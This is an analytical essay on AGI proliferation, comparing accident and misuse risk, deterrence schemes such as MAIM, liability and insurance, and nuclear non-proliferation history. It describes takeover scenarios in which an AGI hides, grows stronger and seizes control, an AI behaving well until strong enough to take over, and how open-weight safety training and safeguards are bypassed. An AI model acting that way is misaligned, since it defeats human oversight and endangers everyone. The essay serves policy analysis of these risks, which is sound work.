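An unaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe as soon as somebody runs it, perhaps while its builder is still testing it. To prevent that, somebody must stop the builder before the system exists, or at least before it is strong enough to escape. An aligned AGI would cause a catastrophe only if somebody ordered it to, so a government could in principle let people build such systems and control what they do with them. But the danger would last as long as the system does, because even an owner who has behaved well for ten years could change their mind, sell the system or lose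 it to a thief.

The two arguments also concern different people. The accident argument covers everyone who might build AGI carelessly, including people with good intentions. The misuse argument covers only people who want to do harm. They are a much smaller share of a larger population, because someone who could never train an AGI might still rent, steal or download one. Nielsen's example of people with this motive is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. The cult seems to have lacked the competence to kill more, and an obedient AGI could supply that competence.

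Solving alignment would remove the danger of accidents if the solution reached every builder, but it would also make misuse possible. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that nobody can use an AGI to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably carries out their plans. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. For instance, a developer could design its system to refuse harmful requests. This would protect the public from the system's users only while the developer decides what the system refuses, and it would not protect the public from the developer.

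A few actors having AGI is easier to tolerate if misuse is the only danger. Five governments can watch one another, make agreements, and choose not to attack. If accidents are also a danger, limiting AGI to five careless builders helps only by reducing the number of attempts, because good intentions alone don't prevent accidents.

### Herd's scenario

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, described in 2024 how a world that had solved alignment might still destroy itself. He hoped someone would convince him he was wrong.

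His scenario begins with AGIs that follow orders. He expects developers to prefer this to giving AGIs good values of their own, because it is probably easier and lets them correct mistakes along the way. It also suits the people in charge, who tend to like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average.

Nobody then stops the spread. Herd expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI could not do anything like melting the world's GPUs with tiny machines. Its owner would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. The head of a company might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to set off a war. One commenter agreed that companies would leave their rivals alone, since interfering would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business.

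AGIs that can improve themselves then multiply under different owners, until one owner tells its system to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd doubts that better computer security would prevent this, because a hidden system could keep developing new attacks until one worked.

Finally, whoever attacks first and with the least restraint probably wins. Herd compares the situation to a one-time prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, and because they play only once, nobody can punish a betrayal later.

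The comparison is too pessimistic about owners who would rather live in peace than rule the world, since they have a reason to strike only if they fear that somebody else will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner values lasting peace at 1, winning at 0.8, and a failed strike or somebody else's successful strike at 0. If a first strike works 90% of the time, striking is worth 0.72, so the owner should wait as long as the chance of a successful strike by somebody else is below 28%. If each of the other owners has a 2% chance of making one in any year, an owner who looks one year ahead should strike once there are 18 owners, and an owner who looks five years ahead should strike once there are five. Each owner who decides to strike also makes waiting more dangerous for the rest, which gives them more reason to strike.

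Herd suggests several ways out:

- If there are only a few AGIs and their owners have similar values, they could act together to stop further projects. Political pressure beforehand would help, and so might better forms of cooperation that the AGIs themselves devise.
- A loose coalition of AGIs and their owners could watch the whole world for new projects. Herd mentions a suggestion by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that encryption might preserve people's privacy under such a system, but he doesn't know whether this is possible.
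- The first people to talk with an AGI cleverer than themselves might be frightened into declaring a worldwide moratorium on further development. They would enforce it with their AGI, using as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely to win over other governments. Then they would work out how to give an AGI good values of its own and hand over control to it before somebody ruthless took power.

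After discussing the scenario with his readers, Herd put most of his hope in the moratorium. He thought humanity could survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely. He took some encouragement from the nuclear standoff, though it has involved only nine countries so far.

Some commenters doubted that attackers would have such an advantage. One thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description and saw much less reason to expect the same in every other field. With the invented numbers, if a first strike works only half the time, the owner who looks one year ahead waits to strike until there are 47 owners instead of 18. Another commenter noted that a first strike capable of winning would itself be a pivotal act, which Herd had said would be hard to carry out.

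Another objection is that every owner would have a superhuman adviser. If treating the situation as a fight to the finish would lead to disaster, and a cooperative alternative existed, the advisers would tell their owners. This is a good answer to the concern about a war that nobody wanted, because the two governments in Krueger's discussion would presumably have listened. It helps less against an owner who expects to win, or one who wants the disaster, like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo. An honest adviser might also have to report that a rival was about to strike. Advice would therefore reduce tensions mainly if the advisers could also find a way for owners to check on one another.

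Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reached a conclusion similar to Herd's, but in his version the attacks come from misaligned AGIs. Herd thinks such attacks are less likely because he expects that making AGIs follow orders will work. Someone who rejects one version therefore still has to answer the other.

### Open-weight models

One of Herd's commenters pointed out that a model may not keep its good values. Anyone who has an open-weight model can turn it into one that simply obeys, without making it much less capable. Misuse can therefore spread with the weights even when the original developer was careful.

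A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor what people ask, filter the answers, ban users and withdraw the model. According to AISI, it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. People with the weights can also often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a biological weapon.

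CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. They may not need to tamper with GLM-5.2 much to misuse it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test.

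The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the University of Oxford. Removing harmful material from the training text was more than ten times as effective at resisting later tampering as safeguards added after training, with no significant loss of performance. But such huge collections of text are hard to filter accurately, and the institute says that no current method guarantees safety. An AGI, which could do most intellectual work, might also be able to work out what its developer had left out.

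Developers can also delay release, as Z.ai chose to do for about two weeks with GLM-5.3. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding security flaws. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but someone determined to misuse the model can still do so after its release.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse either. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, has used AI to plan attacks, and that most of the models it used were closed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. The owner of a closed model can at least respond when this happens. But open weights let users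 keep their data private and let outside researchers study the models closely, including for safety.

None of these models could give its owner control of the world. They show how misuse can spread, but provide little evidence about how much damage an AGI's owner could do. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* is about harm on a smaller scale, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could all contribute to an attack. When several groups contribute, there are more places to intervene than when a single careless builder is responsible, but someone has to monitor each of them.

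### What the first developer should do

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty owners each have a 5% chance of losing control when they build an AGI, and afterwards a 0.1% chance per year of ordering a catastrophe. If the outcomes are independent, the risk that at least one owner loses control or orders a catastrophe within ten years is 71%. If everyone used a free and perfect alignment method, this would fall to 18%, all from misuse. But if AGI also became so cheap and reliable that there were 200 owners, the risk from misuse alone would be 86%.

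The accident argument therefore weakens as alignment gets easier. A first developer worried only about accidents could publish its method, help others use it, and perhaps give away the finished system so nobody needed to build another. It would have to stop only those who refused the help or couldn't use it safely. If safe methods became standard, it might not have to stop anyone.

Giving away the system would be the worst choice for a developer worried about misuse. Even sharing the alignment method could do harm. Nielsen argues that such harm has already begun, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped start the race to build more powerful systems. He thinks control of AI matters less than the destructive power AI provides, whoever wields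 that power.

The misuse argument calls for lasting limits on who may own an AGI or what they may do with it, such as licences, monitoring of large computing centres, and rules against releasing the most dangerous weights. In another discussion, Herd accepted that a hard ban on open-source AI would probably become necessary, though he thought that was well in the future. Nielsen thinks it would be foolish to assume that laws and institutions will improve fast enough this time, despite a hopeful historical precedent. People in 5000 BCE would probably have expected ruin if individuals gained a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved enough to cope.

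The misuse argument also applies to the developer who is supposed to stop later projects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with the power that a near-monopoly on aligned AGI would bring. If they are right, a pivotal act would not end the danger, because it would leave that power with one owner. The limits would also have to bind that owner and everyone who later took over the system.

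## Why threats deter deliberate harm better than accidents

Governments let people own cars and kitchen knives, and rely largely on the threat of punishment to stop them from killing anyone. Threats would work less well on AGI builders who might cause a catastrophe by accident, because a threat depends on what people expect to happen, and these builders wouldn't expect the accident. If threats worked as well on them, later projects could go ahead with a warning that they would be punished for causing a catastrophe, and nobody would have to stop them by force.

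### What a threat needs

Deterring people from an act means threatening to punish them for it. For the threat to work, they must know which acts are forbidden, believe it will be carried out, and expect others to find out who was responsible. They must also recognise that what they are doing is one of those acts. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling stressed that a threat also needs an assurance that people who comply will not be punished, since people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to hold back.

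MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, condenses later work on deterrence into seven conditions. The target must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line. The party making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and must have the ability and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the target stands to gain, and the target must respond to incentives.

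A threat can deter a ruler who plans to attack a neighbour with an obedient AGI, because he knows he is planning an attack. A threat to punish anyone who causes a catastrophe is less likely to deter a developer who believes its system is safe, because that developer doesn't expect to cause one. The developer may even support the threat while it continues to build the system.

Threatening the system itself after an escape would not help much either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that sanctions, lawsuits and even force may not work against an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The threat therefore has to change the builder's mind while the builder still controls the system.

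### A rule for when a builder goes ahead

A simple rule shows where a threat has to be applied. A builder goes ahead if

*V* > *d*·*S* + *q*·*L*.

*V* is the builder's expected gain, *d* is the chance that others detect the project, and *S* is the penalty for building. The builder estimates the chance of an accident at *q* and would lose *L* if one happened. Threatening to punish accidents raises *L*, while threatening to punish construction raises *S*.

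Two hypothetical builders each expect to gain $10 billion and would value their loss in an accident, including their own deaths, at $1 trillion. One thinks the chance of an accident is 0.01%, and the other thinks it is 2%. The table shows the right-hand side of the rule for each builder under different threats. All the figures are invented.

| Threat | Confident builder (*q* = 0.01%) | Worried builder (*q* = 2%) |
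|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 billion fine after an accident | $0.11 billion | $22 billion |
| $50 billion penalty for building, 30% chance of detection | $15.1 billion | $35 billion |

The worried builder stays out even without a threat, and the confident one goes ahead despite a $100 billion fine for accidents, which adds only $10 million to its expected costs. The fine would change the decision only of a builder who estimated the risk of an accident at between about 0.91% and 1%. If the accident would kill everyone, the fine adds nothing, because nobody would be left to collect it. By contrast, a ruler who orders an attack knows that the harm will happen, so if he expects a 90% chance of being caught, the same penalty adds $90 billion to his expected costs.

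The penalty for building stops both builders because its effect doesn't depend on what they believe about accidents. But somebody must have at least a 20% chance of finding the project in this example, and must find it before the system can escape. Governments can partly make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, but a penalty imposed after the catastrophe is no better than the fine.

The rule may also overstate how much builders fear accidents. If a rival is going to build an equally dangerous system anyway, holding back doesn't save a builder from the catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first. A catastrophe would cost both the same amount *D* whoever caused it, so if their systems are equally risky, *D* doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, however large it is. If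 each player thinks its own system is safer, a larger *D* gives it more reason to hurry, because being first is worth an extra *D* times the difference between the two risks. With *D* at $1 trillion, a builder who puts its own risk at 1% and its rival's at 5% would value being first by an extra $40 billion.

Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival won't stop, but other models start earlier. Tan describes one in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites work that treats the race as a problem of trust, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. A believable penalty for building would therefore deter each builder directly and also give each one grounds to expect restraint from the rest. Its own fear of an accident would then become a reason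 to hold back again.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for penalising construction comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it could succeed. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

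The sabotage would escalate. A state might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the motive and the means for such sabotage, and they want governments to make it more predictable through measures such as discussing red lines in advance and allowing inspections.

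MAIM is pre-emptive, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Pre-emption suits accidents much better than a threat of revenge does. A rival may fear that the builder of a superintelligence will keep control of it and use it to dominate, or will lose control of it. Either way, the rival acts on its own estimate of the danger, so a builder that is confident in its safety measures can still be a target. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would have good reason to worry about a loss of control.

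Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs carry out AI research with no people involved. They consider this the most likely route to dominance and a plausible way to lose control, since the AIs would be designing their successors with little oversight. Threats tied to this red line could also deter accidents, because a builder knows whether it has handed its research over to AIs, even if it is wrong about whether that is safe.

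Critics doubt the line would be so clear in practice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. According to MIRI, AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, and a finished model can gain abilities through later training or better software. Waiting for full automation would also leave very little time to respond.

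Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. This example fits hostile acts, because attackers know what they are doing and are unsure only how much they can get away with. A builder who thinks its work is harmless is more likely to read a vague line in its own favour, so deterring accidents takes more precise lines than deterring attacks.

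Detecting a rival's progress is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less hardware than they expected. False alarms are dangerous too. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake a national cloud computing service for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it.

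False alarms also weaken deterrence, for the reason Schelling gave. If a country has a 60% chance of being sabotaged when it builds and a 20% chance when it doesn't, only the 40-percentage-point difference gives it a reason to refrain, which is a third less than if there were no false alarms.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and most companies' security is lax enough for a capable state to spy on them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that states could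 detect the first superintelligence projects. The proliferation argument is more about the twentieth builder, who will need less hardware and may attract no attention. Whether anyone can detect chips and training runs by then will depend on treaties as much as on spying.

Sabotage may not do enough damage to deter anyone, either. MIRI notes that developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. For example, if a project would earn $10 billion without interference and lose its $2 billion investment if sabotaged, it is worth starting unless the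 chance of successful sabotage is above 83%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. States can push the rival towards safer methods by reserving their harshest threats for the riskiest ones, and the rival must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This helps prevent accidents, but protection has its own dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes.

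It is doubtful that a state would dare to carry out such a strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they accept that one might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

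In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, whether or not America controlled it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These inputs are personal judgements that Delaney treats as largely independent, and even his favourable outcome may only delay one leading project.

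MAIM also depends on the saboteur taking the danger seriously. If governments worry as little about accidents as the builders do, only the fear of domination can motivate them to sabotage a project. That fear might be strong enough for the United States and China to restrain each other, but it gives neither of them much reason to attack a second-tier company in a friendly country. Such a company has no prospect of ruling the world but could still lose control of an AGI.

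### Liability and insurance

Threats can prevent accidents, as liability law shows. Drivers don't intend to crash, but the prospect of paying for the damage gives them a reason to fix their brakes. Liability works here because people know that accidents happen and can choose how careful to be and whether to drive at all. An AGI company that expected to pay for any harm it caused would have a similar reason to spend money on alignment.

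Liability gives people too little reason to take care when the damage could exceed what they can pay. Lawyers call such people *judgment-proof*, and in 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects the care they take. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a company that could pay for all the damage would take it. A company with only $100 million to lose would save just $500,000 in expected damages, so it would skip the precaution. No company could pay for an accident that killed billions of people, and the courts might not survive to hear a claim.

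The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes several changes to tort law in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His shorter article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main faults in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Weil would apply strict liability, so that a developer pays for harm whether or not anyone can prove it was careless. He would also allow punitive damages for what AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

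The extra damages for a near miss would reflect the much larger disaster that the developer had risked. If some kind of carelessness caused a thousand $100 million accidents for every $100 trillion catastrophe, each accident would represent $100 billion of catastrophic risk, and the court would add that sum to the damages. This partly solves the problem of the confident builder. Someone who dismisses the possibility of catastrophe may still admit to a 5% chance of a smaller accident, and would then face $5 billion in expected punitive damages.

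But few companies could pay $100 billion. If there were a million small accidents for every catastrophe, the extra charge would be an affordable $100 million, so the method works best where near misses are common. Weil accepts that liability is unlikely to deter enough where developers don't expect near misses. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over might cause no near misses. Developers could also learn to prevent the small, expensive accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

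Courts would have trouble estimating the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Commentary from LawAI, a research organisation, acknowledges this but argues that every programme for reducing AI risk, whether through regulation, subsidies or charity, depends on some such estimate. That is fair, although a regulator who can require a precaution needs less exact numbers than a court that must put a price on the risk.

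Compulsory insurance may be the most useful remedy for overconfidence. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends it for certain uses of AI, and a notice for a talk at Harvard (2026) describes Weil's version, in which the required cover rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurer sets the premium by its own estimate of the risk. A builder who puts the yearly chance of an accident at 0.01% would value $10 billion of cover at $1 million a year, but if the insurer puts the chance at 1%, the builder must pay at least $100 million. The builder pays before anything goes wrong, so the premium works like a charge for building. But the insurer can pay only up to a limit, and would have no reason to charge for damage beyond it.

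Tan proposes that developers deposit capital before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. In his two-player model, the deposit would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to make a private developer as cautious as society would want. He concedes that nobody could post a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller one would still discourage some unsafe deployment. However, a developer who expected to win lasting dominance might accept losing the deposit.

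Liability and insurance are most promising for large companies, which have assets and customers to lose and must answer to courts. These companies will probably build AGI first. Liability and insurance do little to restrain a secret government project, or a small group that has no money and doesn't tell insurers what it is training.

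## Why far fewer states built nuclear weapons than was predicted

The best evidence about what can restrain governments comes from nuclear weapons. Around 1960, many experts reasoned about the bomb much as Yudkowsky reasons about AGI. They expected one country after another to build the bomb, because costs were falling and knowledge was spreading. More countries became able to build nuclear weapons, but most of them never built any.

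### The forecasts

The best-known forecast dates from 21 March 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had the bomb. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that an American president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25. Kennedy was defending his attempt to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified the forecast with "unless we are successful". During his 1960 election campaign he had predicted an even faster spread, with 10, 15 or 20 nations having a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

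Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the 1963 warning to a secret memorandum that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had sent the president a month earlier. McNamara listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon after, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

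American intelligence agencies began writing joint estimates of nuclear proliferation in 1957. That year, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), they thought up to ten more countries could produce nuclear weapons and were almost certain that a growing number would have them within a decade. By June 1963, three months after Kennedy's warning, they were less worried. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) lists eight countries with the resources to build a usable nuclear force within ten years, six of which were also on McNamara's list. But the agencies believed that only China had started a weapons programme, thought Israel would probably try, and expected no widespread proliferation. They judged that political determination and strategic aims would probably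 matter more than wealth or technical skill.

Independent experts were usually more pessimistic. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, attributes many of the early errors to forecasters emphasizing technology over intent. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, soon offered Canada as a counterexample, since they estimated that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957. But Beaton lost his optimism after China's first test in 1964, and in 1966 he thought there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

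### What happened

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the four that had weapons in 1963, plus China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. A tenth state, South Africa, had nuclear weapons briefly. According to Lavoy, it began a crash programme in 1973 and produced six bombs that aircraft could deliver, then ended the programme in 1989 and dismantled the bombs. Kennedy had feared 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were at most seven that year, counting India, which had tested a device the year before.

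*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, but only ten acquired deliverable weapons. Summaries of the paper disagree about whether 16 or 17 started programmes. Either way, about two-thirds of the countries that gave up did so before starting a programme, while most of those that started one acquired weapons. The countries that started were probably more determined to begin with, but the pattern is also some evidence that governments are easier to dissuade early.

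McNamara's memorandum estimated how long each country would need to test a first bomb and how strongly it wanted one. The table compares some of these estimates with what happened.

| Country | Years to first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons, probably by 1967 |
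| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Did secret research, then stopped |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Never built one |

Motivation was a better guide than ability to which countries would build nuclear weapons. Canada was closer to a bomb than any other country in the table except China, but never tried to build one. Egypt wanted one but lacked nearly everything it needed. India changed its mind about building one after China's test, as McNamara had warned it might.

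Kennedy's warning was conditional and governments acted on it, so the small number of nuclear states does not prove him wrong. Lavoy attributes the slower spread to the priority that President Johnson's administration gave the problem. But five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, the intelligence agencies already expected most countries capable of building nuclear weapons to hold back, so some reasons for restraint must be older than the treaty.

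### The Nth Country Experiment

Secrecy about bomb design probably doesn't explain why so few states built nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began the "Nth Country Experiment" to test whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records. The laboratory gave the job to two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

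The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but only unclassified literature. Their supervisors discussed the design with them only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away. The physicists chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a chain reaction, over the simpler type of bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. They thought implosion was more efficient and a more interesting problem.

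After about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Making the plutonium would have been much harder. The physicists' imaginary country would have needed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, costing about $60 million. Running them would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Three physicists with a workshop might have been able to build a bomb if the ingredients had been as easy to get as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

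The experiment produced only a design on paper. Frank argued that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints, and weapons designers do rely on practical skills they learn from one another. He also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had the advantage over the wartime designers of knowing that a bomb was possible. The experiment didn't test how easily a country could learn to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which takes much knowledge as well as money.

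### Why most countries held back

Some countries wanted a bomb but were stopped by the difficulty of making fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in which a chain reaction can occur. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons because his country couldn't make its own, and both refused. But the richer countries did not lack the money or machinery. In 1963 the CIA estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test. Canada already had three reactors making significant quantities of plutonium. The intelligence agencies thought that only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept the capable countries, other than China and Israel, from having some kind of nuclear weapon.

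For many of these countries, an alliance with a nuclear power made their own bomb less useful and riskier to pursue. West Germany relied on American protection, had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons, and would have provoked the Soviet Union by breaking its promise. The CIA expected German interest to rise if Germans came to doubt that their allies would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Nuclear powers also pressured their allies not to build a bomb. In his entry for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, McNamara wrote only that the Soviet Union prohibited it. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to stop work that could lead to a bomb, and it had to stop Taiwan again in 1988.

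Sweden belonged to no alliance and could probably have tested a bomb by the mid-1960s. Its armed forces wanted one, but the governing Social Democrats kept postponing the decision while public opposition grew. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, a 1996 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan, offers three models that allow for such cases. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to counter a foreign threat. In the domestic politics model, the outcome depends on whether scientists, officers and politicians who would benefit from a programme can win support for it. In the norms model, leaders seek the bomb as a symbol of a great modern nation, or reject it because they want to be seen as responsible.

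All three models can fit the same case. South Africa gave up its bombs as the Soviet threat receded, the white minority government prepared to negotiate with its opponents, and the country tried to end its isolation. With only about thirty countries to study, nobody can separate these causes cleanly. Still, American analysts in 1985 thought nuclear weapons had spread slowly mainly because governments had weaker incentives to build them than people had once believed.

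The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) helped restraint last. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. An article on the history website Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", since it had no effective means of verification, and countries with active weapons programmes, such as India and South Africa, stayed out. Canada had already decided against the bomb, so the treaty cannot explain why it didn't build one. But inspections later gave rivals a way to reassure each other. Argentina and Brazil, for example, opened their plants to joint inspection in the early 1990s and then joined the treaty.

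Most countries abstained from building nuclear weapons even though the nuclear powers did not disarm first. In the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, government advisers had warned that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the American and Soviet arms race continued, and it continued for more than twenty years.

Force probably did the least to prevent proliferation. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, either covertly or jointly with the Soviet Union, which refused. They decided that a small Chinese arsenal did not justify the political damage and the risk of a wider war. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which inspectors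 uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The nuclear case supports Yudkowsky's claim that somebody has to work at prevention, but that work was mostly bargaining, and no country had to disable everyone else's programme.

### Failures, and the regime in 2026

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, supplier countries agreed on stricter common rules for nuclear exports. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded such rules for decades. He had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment company, and he took the company's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through dealers and workshops in several countries. Western governments broke up the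 network only in 2003 and 2004.

Libya also received a bomb design from Khan, but never managed to produce the material for a bomb and gave up its programme in 2003. Buying from Khan saved his customers time, but each still had to build and run its own enrichment plant. North Korea, which also had a reactor for making plutonium, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The number of nuclear states has not grown since, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warns that the nonproliferation regime is weakening while countries rely more on nuclear weapons (The News, *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, 2026). Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

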